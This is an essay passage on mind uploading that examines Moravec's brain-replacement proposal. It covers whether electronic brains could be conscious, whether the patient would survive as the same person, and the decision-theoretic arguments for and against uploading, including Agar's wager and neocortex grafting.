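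In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalism, neither of which he finds entirely compelling. On the first, machines without some biological feature will never manage the sophisticated behaviour that consciousness requires, while on the second they might manage all of it and still feel nothing. The difference would matter a great deal to a patient whose neurons were being replaced. In the first case, the surgeon's tests would probably reveal that something was wrong, and engineers could stop or try again, but in the second nobody would find out.

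### Real needs and simulated ones

Biological naturalists can answer Kanai and Ma's challenge by naming metabolism as what a simulation lacks, but they also need to explain what metabolism contributes. If it affects experience by changing how neurons signal, engineers can try to reproduce the change. Block thinks metabolism could matter without changing the computation. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post on his paper, he concedes that critics may describe the physical mechanism that carries out a computation as a further computation at a smaller scale, but replies that this must eventually end in something that isn't a computation. He may be right, but even the lowest level has causes and effects, and he has not shown that only living things could have the ones that matter.

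In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. One of Seth's own footnotes supports this. In the 1990s, the engineer Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some of the circuits depended on how far their parts were from the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. These silicon circuits weren't alive, but they depended on their material as much as Seth says neurons do.

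A programmer could also simulate the needs. An emulated person might have a simulated body whose blood sugar falls unless the person eats, in a program that ends if it falls too far. The article *Can artificial systems become conscious?* accepts that such variables differ physically from real metabolism but argues that this difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary. Something could still be at stake for the person even if an operator could rescue them by typing in a new number, just as a diabetic's distress is real even though a doctor can rescue them with an injection of glucose. Jonas would have a better objection than the possibility of rescue, which is that the computer is unharmed when the simulated body dies, so the only thing that physically exists had no need to keep going.

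### At risk, or easily damaged?

"Fragile" can mean easily damaged or dependent on constant self-repair. A wine glass is easily damaged, but it doesn't have to do anything to go on existing. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* has to keep rebuilding itself like any other cell, yet it survives more than a thousand times the dose of radiation that would kill a person. The radiation breaks its DNA into hundreds of pieces, which it puts back together within hours. Jonas's argument concerns the risk that comes with having to maintain oneself, and gives no reason to value being easily damaged. Moravec's complaint about protein was mainly that it is easily damaged. An engineer could in principle remove that weakness without removing the need for upkeep.

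A backup shouldn't matter either. If someone had secretly recorded your whole brain last night, in enough detail to rebuild it, your death would be less final, but a toothache would hurt as much as it did yesterday. If feeling depends on need, it must depend on what is happening in the body at the time, not on whether death would be permanent.

### What Moravec would have to change

Campero and colleagues grade objections to digital consciousness by how much they rule out. The weakest imply only that the right computation isn't enough. Stronger ones imply that digital machines would struggle to provide what is needed, and the strongest that they never could. Objections to Moravec's operation can be graded the same way.

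| What consciousness might require | Who suggests it | Effect on the operation |
|---|---|---|
| A living system that makes its own parts | Jonas, Evan Thompson, Seth | Rules out every ordinary electronic brain, but not artificial living tissue |
| A body with real needs, living or not | Man and Damasio | The patient has to keep a vulnerable body |
| Electrical rhythms across the brain | Godfrey-Smith | The new parts must physically produce them, so a program on an ordinary computer won't do |
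| Electrochemical signalling | Block | The new parts must signal in a similar way, in whatever material |
| Computation tied to one device | Kleiner's 2024 paper | Allows analog parts, but not a digital program |
| Most of what a neuron's chemistry does | Cao | The parts may have to be nearly neurons |

Only the first of these would defeat Moravec's plan to replace the brain with electronics of any kind. Even then, the living replacement would not have to be based on carbon, since Seth allows for life that isn't. Silicon would be awkward, however, because, as Campero and colleagues point out, a silicon creature breathing oxygen would exhale sand.

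Moravec might have accepted living parts, because in 1989 he expected engineers to use biological materials where they were suitable. Such parts could resist radiation better than neurons do and repair themselves for longer. The patient could also have backups, since a stored record doesn't have to be conscious as long as someone can use it to build a new living brain. For a mortal computation, the record would have to include every quirk of the old brain.

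But living parts could not provide the faster thinking that Moravec wanted most. Cells depend on molecules drifting through water, and nobody could speed that up a thousandfold. If consciousness requires life, a person might still escape ageing and many kinds of injury, but they could not switch their mind from "slow" to "fast", as Moravec imagined, to keep up with the machines.

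## Would the result be the same person?

An electronic brain could be fully conscious and still belong to somebody new. Chalmers explains this with an imagined twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kinds of experience, so the two are qualitatively identical. But they are not numerically identical, because if Chalmers died, the twin would still be alive. That might be some consolation to Chalmers, but he would not have survived. Moravec thought the mind in the computer would be the patient, not a digital twin. More than half of the philosophers who answered a similar question in a 2020 survey said the patient would die.

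### The matter transmitter

In his 1986 essay, Moravec approached the question through the matter transmitter of science fiction, which would do for solid objects what a fax machine does for photographs. A fax machine scans a photograph, sends the brightness of each point along a wire and prints a duplicate at the other end. A matter transmitter would identify an object's atoms one at a time, knock each out of place and send a description to a receiver, which would build a duplicate from a local supply of atoms. If a person stepped into the transmitter, someone exactly like them would walk out of the receiver.

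Moravec then imagined two mishaps. In the first, the receiver is switched off and the traveller dies. But the transmitter does the same thing to the traveller's body on every successful trip, so perhaps every trip is fatal. In the second, two receivers pick up the signal and two people walk out who both remember stepping in, and neither has a better claim to be the traveller.

According to body identity, a person is defined by the stuff of a particular body and survives only if that stuff continues. In both cases, then, the transmitter is "an execution device", and whoever walks out is an impostor, however sincere. According to pattern identity, Moravec's own view, the pattern and process that make up the traveller pass through the beam into the new body, so the traveller never stops existing. If there are two receivers, both people who walk out are the traveller.

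Moravec compared pattern identity only with the view that a person must keep the same atoms, which made pattern identity look stronger than it is. The same-atoms view is easy to reject because a living body replaces its matter all the time, and Chalmers suspects that nobody holds it. Many philosophers think instead that a person needs a continuing brain or living body. Its atoms can come and go, so their turnover is no evidence against this view.

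### One message, many copies

Moravec illustrated pattern identity with the sentence "I am not jelly". As he typed, the sentence went from his brain through his computer's circuits and eventually into every copy of the book. He argued that these were all one message, while "I am not peanut butter" would be a second. A message is lost only when the last written copy is gone and nobody remembers it well enough to reconstruct it. Likewise, he thought, a momentary copy of someone's state does not create a second person.

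People keep changing, however, and Moravec admitted that this complicates the comparison. Two running copies have different experiences and gradually become two people. Moravec thought nothing would be lost if someone killed one of the two copies the instant they arrived, because the other could still do everything the traveller might have done. But if both lived separate lives for a year, killing one would be the murder of a unique human being. He did not say how far the copies had to diverge first, and compared that question to asking when a fetus becomes a person.

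This complication affects his theory more than he acknowledged. If both arrivals are the traveller, they must be the same person as each other, yet a year later Moravec counts them as two. He could avoid the contradiction by saying that anyone who changes enough becomes a different person, so that after a year neither is strictly the traveller. But the same would be true of people who never use a transmitter. Moravec could then promise his patients only that each stage of their lives would closely resemble the one before and develop from it, though he might reply that nobody has ever had more than that.

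### When the original is still there

Chalmers gives one argument that people would not survive uploading and another that they would. In the pessimistic argument, a machine uploads Dave without harming him, which leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave has Dave's brain and body, and it seems natural that he should keep Dave's possessions and friends, because he is Dave. DigiDave is therefore someone else. Now suppose the machine destroys the brain as it scans. It creates DigiDave in the same way, so if he was not Dave while BioDave was alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could make him Dave.

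On the closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough. Dave is therefore BioDave while BioDave exists, and DigiDave if BioDave does not. Many people find this unacceptable, because whether DigiDave is Dave would depend on what happened to somebody else in another room.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a different answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using cases of fission, in which one person splits into two. Suppose surgeons move the two halves of a patient's brain into two new bodies, and both halves work well. If only the left half had survived, it would be natural to say that the patient lived on with half a brain. It would be strange to say that the patient died because the right half survived too. Yet the patient cannot be identical to both survivors, because there are two of them.

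Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, rather than identity. In this relation, a later person's memories, intentions and character continue those of an earlier one. One person can have this relation to two successors, so on this view Dave would have what matters in survival through DigiDave, whether or not BioDave is still alive. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply, though it leaves awkward questions about whether DigiDave has an equal right to Dave's possessions.

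Parfit's view would suit Moravec better than Moravec's own claim that both arrivals are the traveller, because it does not require two people to be one. But it may disappoint a patient who wants to know which of the two they will wake up as. Parfit thinks that once the patient knows how the bodies and minds are related, there is nothing more to find out. Philosophers who think there is more hold a further-fact view.

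### One per cent a month

In Chalmers's optimistic argument, engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. They replace another 1% each month until, after 100 months, none of the old brain is left. The argument has two premises:

1. Each month, the person after the operation is the same person as before it.
2. If that is true of all 100 operations, the person at the end is Dave.

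Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that at least one of the operations kills Dave. Chalmers can then divide that operation into smaller steps, until replacing a single neuron would have to be fatal. In that case, the everyday death of neurons might be killing people without anyone noticing.

The usual objection is that the argument is a sorites, like the puzzle about the heap of sand. Perhaps survival comes in degrees, so that Dave mostly survives each month but is gradually killed over the 100 months. Chalmers finds this hard to accept, and points out that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might then be gradually killing everyone.

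Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* (2013), a blog post on the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, describes a picture of one man that gradually changes into a picture of another. Nobody can say when it stopped showing the first man, but this doesn't prove that the two men are the same. However, the picture's features change, whereas Dave's memories and personality are supposed to stay as they were. If a person is a pattern, nothing essential about Dave has changed, but if a person is a living brain, almost everything has.

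Chalmers then speeds up the replacement. If Dave can survive it over 100 months, he should be able to survive it over several hours, staying conscious throughout. Chalmers regards a continuous stream of consciousness as a very strong reason to think the same person is still there. It is hard to see why minutes or even seconds would differ, and the limit of this series is replacing the whole brain in an instant. So Dave should survive instant destructive uploading, which contradicts the argument about BioDave.

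Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, which he calls "certainly the safest". He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages are essential to survival. A ship can keep its identity while its crew replaces every plank over the years, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship.

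### Does it matter how slowly it happens?

Many people would accept gradual replacement but refuse scan-and-copy. Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that this preference is a mistake. They assume both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They then compare each with instantaneous replacement, in which billions of tiny artificial neurons enter the brain, each learns to imitate one living neuron, and a master switch makes them all take over at once.

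Scan-and-copy may put the new brain across the room, while instantaneous replacement leaves it in the skull. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that a person who went straight from a brain to a computer would move in an "oddly discontinuous" way. But Wiley and Koene point out that an artificial neuron can't occupy the same space as the living one. It sits 10 to 100 microns away, so the neuron's function jumps that distance when it is replaced. For 86 billion neurons, the jumps add up to 860 to 8,600 kilometres. If these jumps are harmless, it is hard to see why a jump of a few metres across an operating theatre would be fatal.

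Wiley and Koene make a similar argument about speed. Replacing a whole brain would take about 100 days at 10,000 neurons a second and one day at a million a second. Since the resulting brain is the same, they see no reason why the patient would survive below a particular speed and die above it, or why a faster procedure would preserve less of the patient. They conclude that people survive either both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy, or neither.

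That conclusion is compatible with pessimism about both procedures, which is Corabi and Schneider's view. Wiley and Koene are optimists, partly for Moravec's reason that two copies of a book contain the same book. If the original brain survives the scan, they would say that one person has branched into two, with equal claims to the original person's past.

The difficulty of drawing a line between slow and fast replacement proves little if there is an independent reason to think the two extremes differ. Weber offers one in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. A car remains the same car if mechanics replace its parts as they wear out, but not if they throw out every part one night and assemble the same model from new ones. Weber thinks speed matters because of what he calls immanent causation, in which an object's own earlier state causes its later state. For this to continue through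 a replacement, enough old parts must remain at each step for the new ones to become part of the object.

Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If engineers replace one part per unit, 97 of the 100 parts are old after ten units. If they replace five per unit, 85 are old, and if they replace ten, 70 are. If they replace all 100 at once, none are old just after the replacement. Weber concludes that gradual replacement changes the same brain from biological to silicon, whereas replacing every part at once destroys the brain and puts another in its place.

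Wiley and Koene could reply that the living neurons do shape the new brain, since the artificial ones learn from them. Weber would say this influence passes through devices that are not yet part of the brain. The two sides disagree about whether a person's mental life must continue in the same hardware or can continue by any reliable means. Weber considers the same-hardware view standard, while Parfit and Moravec would accept other means.

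Moravec's computer might not meet Weber's condition even after a gradual operation. In the 1986 essay, Moravec imagined a machine that keeps shuffling its programs among many processors, so a mind might run on an entirely different set from one moment to the next. He thought this was harmless because the pattern would continue. For Weber, it would be a sudden and complete change of hardware, so a patient who survived months of surgery could still die the first time the computer shuffled its programs.

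Someone who can't decide between these theories still has a reason to prefer gradual replacement. On every theory here on which people survive scan-and-copy, they also survive gradual replacement, and on Weber's they survive only gradual replacement. Wiley and Koene set practical considerations like this aside. But gradual replacement is much further from being possible than scan-and-copy.

### Novels, paintings and performances

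*Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater, 2021) also begins with a fax machine but draws a different lesson from it. As a child, Goldwater wondered how a piece of paper could travel down a telephone line and still be there afterwards. In fact, the sender transmits only information, which the receiver uses to print a new sheet. Goldwater argues that a person could be uploaded only if the person were information, an abstract object like a novel. A novel survives as long as any copy does, whereas a painting is lost when the original is destroyed, even if a perfect copy remains. He thinks the leading theories of personal identity, including those based on memory, treat people more like paintings.

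Moravec embraced the comparison with a text. But people, unlike novels, feel pain and wonder what will happen to them, so he needed the "process" as well as the "pattern". Hundreds of libraries may have a symphony's score, but every time an orchestra plays it, that is a separate performance. A second post on Conscious Entities suggests that a person may be like one session of a computer game, in which case an exact replay would be a twin. Gradual replacement might keep the same process going while its parts change, but scan-and-copy ends that process and starts another with the same pattern.

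Towards the end of his essay, Moravec relied more and more on the pattern alone. He wondered whether a person's future experiences might be implicit in a complete description of that person, and feel just as real even if nobody ran the description as a program. He then said he was not prepared to take the idea any further. If it were true, erasing every copy would harm no one, and nobody would need the operation or a backup. Moravec's proposal therefore depends on a running process, but he did not say what makes a process that stops in one machine and starts in another the same process.

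Goldwater also denies that gradual replacement is uploading, just as renewing a sheet of paper bit by bit isn't faxing it. He thinks Chalmers and his critics disagreed because they were describing different procedures. Corabi and Schneider argued that, however slow the upload, there must be a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and a new mind begins. Chalmers replied that there is no such moment if engineers replace neurons one at a time. Moravec's surgeon combines elements of both procedures, moving the work of each clump of neurons to a separate machine but keeping that machine connected to the living brain.

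### If people are organisms

Some philosophers, including Eric Olson, hold that a person is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal stays alive. On this view, nobody could survive scan-and-copy, because a scanner cannot turn a living animal into data. But Weber points out that the usual version of this view doesn't treat the brain as essential to the animal. After gradual replacement, a person with a silicon brain in a living body could therefore be the same animal as before, just as a patient with an artificial heart is.

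On Olson's view, a patient could survive Moravec's schoolboy version of the operation, because the new parts stay in the head. But in the version from the essays, the patient would die when the surgeon disconnected the old body, even if the program carried on the conversation without a pause.

The organism view is a simple and plausible account of what people are. Its main difficulty is a case like Bernal's, in which a brain goes on thinking in a cylinder without the rest of the body. Most people would say the person is still there. Some defenders of the view agree and say that the animal can survive as a brain, because the brain supports the abilities characteristic of its kind. Weber argues that a gradually replaced brain could support those abilities too, which would make this version of the view more favourable to Moravec.

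### What philosophers answered in 2020

The website PhilPapers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020. One question asked whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death, and another asked the same about a teletransporter that builds the traveller from new matter. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for people who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

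| Question | Survival | Death | Other | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27.46% | 54.23% | 18.80% | 1,016 |
| Teletransporter | 35.24% | 40.06% | 25.52% | 1,575 |

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading raises no harder problems of identity than moving a person to another body. If so, the share of respondents who considered uploading death was probably larger than the share who said the same of the teletransporter because some doubt that a computer could have a mind. The comparison is rough, because everyone was asked about the teletransporter, while a random sixth of respondents had to answer the uploading question and the rest could choose whether to answer it. The uploading question also didn't distinguish gradual replacement from scan-and-copy, so the survey cannot show how many philosophers share Chalmers's preference.

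On personal identity in general, 43.65% favoured a psychological view, 19.07% a biological view and 14.86% a further-fact view. Psychological views were much more popular than the belief that people would survive uploading. Some of the difference may come from philosophers who, like Weber, think a mind has to continue in the same hardware.

Theories of identity seem to affect the answers. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 67% of those with a psychological view thought a person would survive the teletransporter and 22% thought the person would die. Among those with a biological view, 12% chose survival and 70% chose death.

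### What a backup is worth

Suppose someone dies in an accident and their family starts up a copy that a machine recorded the night before. Assume the copy is conscious and accurate.

| What survival requires | What the backup is worth to the person who died |
|---|---|
| The same pattern (Moravec) | Nearly everything, except the hours since the recording |
| Relation R, by any reliable route (Parfit) | Perhaps almost as much as ordinary survival |
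| Being the closest continuer | Survival, if nothing closer to the person still exists |
| The same continuing hardware (Weber) | Nothing, because the copy is someone else |
| The same living organism (Olson) | Nothing, because the animal is dead |

Even on Moravec's view, the value of a backup depends on its age. If the recording is a year old when its owner dies in an accident, the copy lacks the owner's last year of experiences. Moravec said that killing one of two copies after a year apart would be murder, so the accident must also destroy a unique human being, although "most of you would be saved". A recording from childhood would save far less. The owner therefore has reason to make backups often, as well as to keep several.

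The closest-continuer view makes timing important in another way. If the family starts the copy while the owner is in a coma, the copy is someone else, because the owner is still there. If the owner then dies, either the copy suddenly becomes the owner, or it remains someone else and the owner doesn't survive, only because the family started the copy an hour too early.

Weber compares restoring a lost object to rebuilding a crumbled statue by Michelangelo, which he says would be a replica even if someone put all the original matter back in place. Some will disagree, since a watchmaker can take a watch apart and reassemble the same watch. But the watchmaker keeps the parts, whereas a backup contains only a description of them. If Weber is right, the three independent backups in the earlier example might preserve a record of the person for a million years, but they would not preserve the person.

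A backup could still be worth making for other people's sake. The copy could look after the dead person's children or finish their work, which might matter a great deal to the person making the backup. Moravec expected people with recent backups to go on fearing death. He called this fear an "evolutionary hangover" from a time when each person had only one copy, but it would be justified if survival requires the same brain.

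## Does the argument give anyone a good reason to replace their brain?

Someone who is about to die has a fairly good reason to accept an operation that might save them, even if it probably won't. A healthy person usually has a better option, which is to keep their brain and wait. Transhumanists often offer both of them the same advice:

1. Death and mental decline are bad for the person who suffers them.
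2. Nobody can keep repairing a biological brain for ever.
3. People can keep repairing or copying a machine.
4. So people should move into machines when they can.

Moravec's argument gives someone a good reason to replace their brain only if they would survive the replacement, which depends on whether the doubts about consciousness and identity are justified. Even someone without those doubts would need to know what they were giving up and whether they would be better off waiting.

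### Three versions after Moravec

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, gave the fullest defence of the second step in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). He tried to explain why bodies wear out, which Moravec had not done. Each cell runs thousands of chemical processes, and random errors sometimes occur in each. Minsky argued that these errors take too many forms for any low-level system to correct them all. To repair larger damage, a body would need a catalogue of which cells belong where, and genes contain no such plan. Many computers, by contrast, keep spare copies of their most important programs and regularly check them.

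The lack of a catalogue of the brain's cells is a weaker objection to biological repair than Minsky thought. To replace a brain with electronics, engineers would first have to record which cells it has and what they do. Doctors could use the same record to guide biological repairs.

Minsky also wanted more capacity. He cited the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who found that people cannot learn and later remember more than about two bits per second for long. At that rate, twelve hours of learning a day for 100 years comes to about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. So Minsky, like Moravec, thought a long life would not be enough. But when he tried his ideas on several audiences, at least three-quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, so even the first step, living longer, is controversial.

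Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, added a timetable in which biotechnology comes first. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected it to overcome most major diseases and slow ageing dramatically in the 2010s. In the 2020s, robots the size of blood cells would repair the body from inside. People would eventually use billions of them to scan their brains, then store the scan as a backup or rebuild the brain in a faster material. The book's opening chapter, online as Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes present bodies as "frail and subject to a myriad of failure modes".

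The medical part of this timetable has gone badly. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40. That did not happen, and in 2024 he said that by 2029 diligent people would gain back a year of life expectancy for every year they lived.

The Transhumanist FAQ, part of Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, is more cautious. It presents uploading as one of several ways to go beyond present human abilities, along with making many smaller improvements to a biological body. "There is no 'it' that everything hinges on," it says of transhumanism as a whole. For now, it recommends living healthily, saving money for future treatments and signing up for cryonics, which means having one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival.

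Some transhumanists reject uploading. IEET's *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same* describes uploading a mind and then killing the body as bizarrely counterproductive for anyone who wants to go on existing. It lists periodic repair of the living body as an alternative.

### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) argued against the operation in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* without settling whether machines can think. He treated the decision as a bet, which he called Searle's Wager. If Kurzweil is right, people who upload live on with vastly greater powers, while those who refuse live on with whatever improvements a biological brain allows. If Searle is right, people who upload die and leave an unconscious machine behind, while those who refuse lose nothing. Agar thought that a 20% chance of Searle being right, or even less, was enough to make uploading irrational.

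Agar's first reason was that the people who face this choice will probably have a lot to lose. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey predicted that medicine would reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than those years pass. De Grey thought this could let people live for a thousand years. Agar expected it to happen before uploading, which requires a complete understanding of the brain. He made an exception for the terminally ill, who might reasonably take the risk if uploading came first.

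The other reason is that a much larger benefit may not be worth much more to the person who gets it. Agar pointed out that most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though the expected winnings are $100,000 either way. A long, healthy life with a somewhat better brain would already satisfy most of people's desires. Someone with a vastly greater mind might also stop caring about what they care about now. Agar suspected that the thought of no longer caring about their children would horrify parents as much as the thought of being unable to protect them.

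However, the lottery is a poor comparison for Agar's own example, because the ticket for the larger prize has a one in a thousand chance of winning, whereas someone with a 20% doubt about uploading thinks it has an 80% chance of working.

Agar applied the wager to gradual replacement as well as scan-and-copy. He was happy for people to replace peripheral parts of the brain, such as those that process vision. But he thought a series of replacements must include a decisive event, perhaps spread over several operations, after which the person's mind runs mainly on electronics. He advised people to stop well before that event.

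### Levy's reply and Agar's answer

In his 2010 book, Agar wrote that the wager required only a nonzero probability that Searle was right. Neil Levy, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that far too many actions carry some chance of death for this to be a useful rule. His examples, according to IEET, included crossing the road and getting the brain implants that Agar approved of. Levy also thought uploading was probably less likely to be fatal than Agar supposed.

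His other main objection was that Agar assessed the risk for people of the future, who may have centuries to lose, but the benefits for people today, who would be delighted with a few extra decades. IEET illustrates the difference with a choice between a guaranteed £1 million and a 1% chance of £150 million. Most people would take the million, but somebody who already has many millions might prefer the gamble. Similarly, people who already have long lives and improved brains might care more about what only uploading can offer.

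Agar answered in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), a post by the philosopher John Danaher on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Agar conceded that the size of the risk matters but argued that it is high enough. He said that when well-informed people with no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He imagined an all-knowing being who offers you a bet on your philosophical beliefs. If they are true, you win a small sum of money, and if they are false, you die. Agar was fairly sure that everything is physical, but would not bet his life on it.

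Danaher objected that this only restates the wager. The restatement is also unfair, because the prize is so small. Hardly anyone would accept a 1% chance of death for a small sum, but many patients accept that risk for an operation that could give them decades of life.

On the benefits, Agar replied that minds as large as Kurzweil imagined might merge and lose their individuality, and that their values might be alien to ours. Danaher replied that uploading need not lead to anything so extreme, but that a more modest version might offer little more than an improved biological life.

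### Forty years against ten thousand

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a person has 40 years left in their biological body and would live for 10,000 as a machine, roughly the average in the earlier example with three backups and a common cause of failure. If the operation doesn't preserve them, they die at once. Let p be the chance that they survive it. If every year has the same value, uploading is the better bet when

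p × 10,000 > 40, which means p > 0.004.

So uploading would need only a 0.4% chance of working to match refusing. With Agar's figure of 80%, uploading would give an expected 8,000 years, compared with 40 for refusing. His advice to refuse can be right only if later years are worth less or the person has far more than 40 years to lose.

The table shows the lowest chance of survival that would justify uploading under four ways of valuing years. The last column applies if medicine can extend biological life to 1,000 years, as de Grey hoped.

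| How the person values years | 40 biological years left | 1,000 biological years left |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 0.4% | 10% |
| A life must be four times as long to be worth twice as much | 6.3% | 32% |
| Only the first 200 years count | 20% | 100% |
| Each year counts 1% less than the one before | 33% | Over 99.9% |

The third row might suit someone who shares Agar's worry about changing values and expects to care about entirely different things after two centuries. If biological medicine can keep this person alive that long, they gain nothing by uploading.

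Agar's 80% is only the chance that computers can think. The patient also needs an accurate replacement, and needs to be the person who wakes up. If someone puts the chance of an accurate replacement at 90%, of consciousness at 80% and of still being the same person at 50%, their chance of survival is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

With 40 biological years left, a 36% chance justifies uploading in every row, though only narrowly in the last. With 1,000 years left, it justifies uploading only in the first two rows. Agar's advice therefore depends heavily on medicine that doesn't exist yet. Kurzweil's timetable supports Agar, because Kurzweil predicted that biotechnology would defeat ageing before uploading arrived, and people would then have much more to lose by uploading.

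The first row is also flawed because a bigger promise lowers the required chance of survival. Moravec's patients could think a thousand times faster. If what counts is how long a life feels, 10,000 years become ten million, and the required chance falls to 0.0004%. A company selling the operation could lower it further by promising more, without any evidence that its customers survive.

### Waiting, and people who can't wait

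Uploading that destroys the brain is irreversible, but someone who refuses this year can accept next year. Suppose engineers have a 50% chance of making an accurate replacement today and will have a 90% chance in 20 years. With the same odds for consciousness and identity as before, the chance of survival would rise from 20% to 36%. If the person has a 10% chance of dying during the wait, and every year counts equally, the expected numbers of machine years are

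upload now: 0.20 × 10,000 = 2,000

wait 20 years: 0.90 × 0.36 × 10,000 = 3,240.

Waiting is clearly better, and it also gives the person up to 20 more biological years. If the chance of dying before then is 50%, waiting gives only 1,800, so uploading now is slightly better. A healthy young adult should therefore wait for even small improvements, while waiting may be too risky for a very old person.

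But what improves with waiting is mostly the engineering. Early patients could reveal that replacements damage memory or fail after a year, but nobody could tell from their reports whether they were conscious or had survived. In this example, the chance of survival would be 40% even if the engineering were perfect.

The risk would be much smaller if a scanner could record the brain without harming it. The person could keep living, and their family could wait until their death to start the copy. Agar objected to making copies while the original stays alive because he doubted that ordinary people could live safely alongside beings whose powers kept growing. A recording that nobody runs doesn't raise that problem during the person's lifetime.

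Nobody can make such a recording today, so the nearest choice is whether to have one's brain preserved for a later scan. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, an essay from the Brain Preservation Foundation, presents refusal as the fatal mistake. In its imagined future, a century from now, people ask why their grandparents rejected brain preservation and uploading when they could have had both. The essay overstates the case that a scan would save the person, but preserving someone who has already died can't shorten their biological life. The main drawbacks are the expense and, if doctors have to begin before death, the loss of the patient's last days.

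### Replacing only what is failing

Agar's wager is much weaker against the version in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, where Moravec suggested replacing grey matter only "as it begins to fail". Moravec's patient gives up tissue that is about to stop working anyway, rather than the healthy brain that Agar's typical patient gives up. Each piece of the brain is therefore in a similar position to one of Agar's terminally ill patients.

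Suppose a small brain area that helps a person recognise faces is dying and no treatment can save it. If electronics can support consciousness, an electronic replacement preserves whatever the area contributed to the person's experience. If they can't, that contribution disappears, as it would have without the operation, but the person can still recognise their children. Apart from the risks of surgery, the replacement is therefore at least as good as doing nothing. The same is true for each dying area that follows, including the one whose replacement makes the brain mostly electronic.

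Agar compared gradual replacement to a form of Alzheimer's disease that the patient never notices, because the implants take over the functions of the lost neurons. This objection is weaker for someone who already has Alzheimer's. But if Searle is right, the family could spend years caring for a machine that behaves exactly like their father, without knowing that he is gone.

Timing is also a problem, because replacing tissue late may lose the information it held, and replacing it early risks the years it would still have worked. The argument also justifies replacing only dying tissue, so it gives no reason to replace healthy neurons to gain speed, which Moravec wanted most, or to move the finished mind to another machine.

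### Keeping the brain biological

Electronics may not be the only way to replace failing tissue. In 1994 Minsky suggested replacing worn-out parts of the brain with fetal cells grown in the laboratory. He admitted that the new tissue would not contain the lost knowledge, but thought this might not matter much, because the brain probably stores each piece of knowledge in several places and could retrain the new part.

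Jean Hébert, a neuroscientist, has worked towards a more systematic version for the neocortex. According to Fight Aging!'s *Towards Progressive Replacement of the Aging Neocortex*, the idea comes partly from how brains respond to damage. A slow-growing tumour, unlike a stroke, gives the neocortex time to form new networks and keep many of its abilities. Surgeons might therefore be able to replace old tissue with young tissue slowly enough for the brain to move its functions into each new piece. At 2% a year, replacing the whole neocortex would take 50 years. The first grafts would then be 50 years old, and surgeons could start replacing those.

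Hébert now manages a US government programme to develop such grafts, though its official purpose is to treat brain damage rather than ageing. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) launched the programme, Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT), in July 2025, according to HHS's *ARPA-H Launches Program to Restore Brain Function and Return Patients to Independence* (2025). Researchers will make unspecialised cells develop into neocortical tissue and graft it into damaged brains. They will then measure whether the grafts connect with neighbouring tissue, form the normal layers and restore lost abilities, according to ARPA-H's *FRONT*.

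The agency has since chosen a team led by Sophrosyne Biosciences, according to ARPA-H's announcement *FRONT program selects performer team*. The work has three phases over five years and uses only stem cells derived from adults. Hébert said in the announcement that no existing technology can repair damaged neocortex, restore its normal connections and recover its function. Fight Aging!'s *ARPA-H Launches Program to Develop Replacement Brain Tissue* identifies growing suitable tissue from a patient's own cells as the biggest challenge.

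Replacing old neurons with young ones would avoid the doubt about whether electronics can be conscious, and the patient would remain the same living organism. On Moravec's theory of identity, however, biological replacement could be the riskier choice. An accurate electronic part would reproduce the connections that the old tissue had learned, while a graft of young neurons would start without them. If the brain didn't move a memory elsewhere before the old tissue was removed, part of the pattern would be lost, even though the patient had a younger and healthier brain.

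If grafts do work, patients with failing brain tissue could refuse an electronic part without losing the function, so Agar's wager would again apply to them. The electronic part would still have the advantage for anyone who wanted to think faster or make backups.

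## What would durable digital minds mean for the long-run future?

Durable minds could carry civilisation through disasters that would kill every human, but they might keep little of what people now value. Moravec accepted both points. He thought machines would inherit the future whether or not anyone had the operation, and he regarded them as humanity's descendants.

### Machines as heirs

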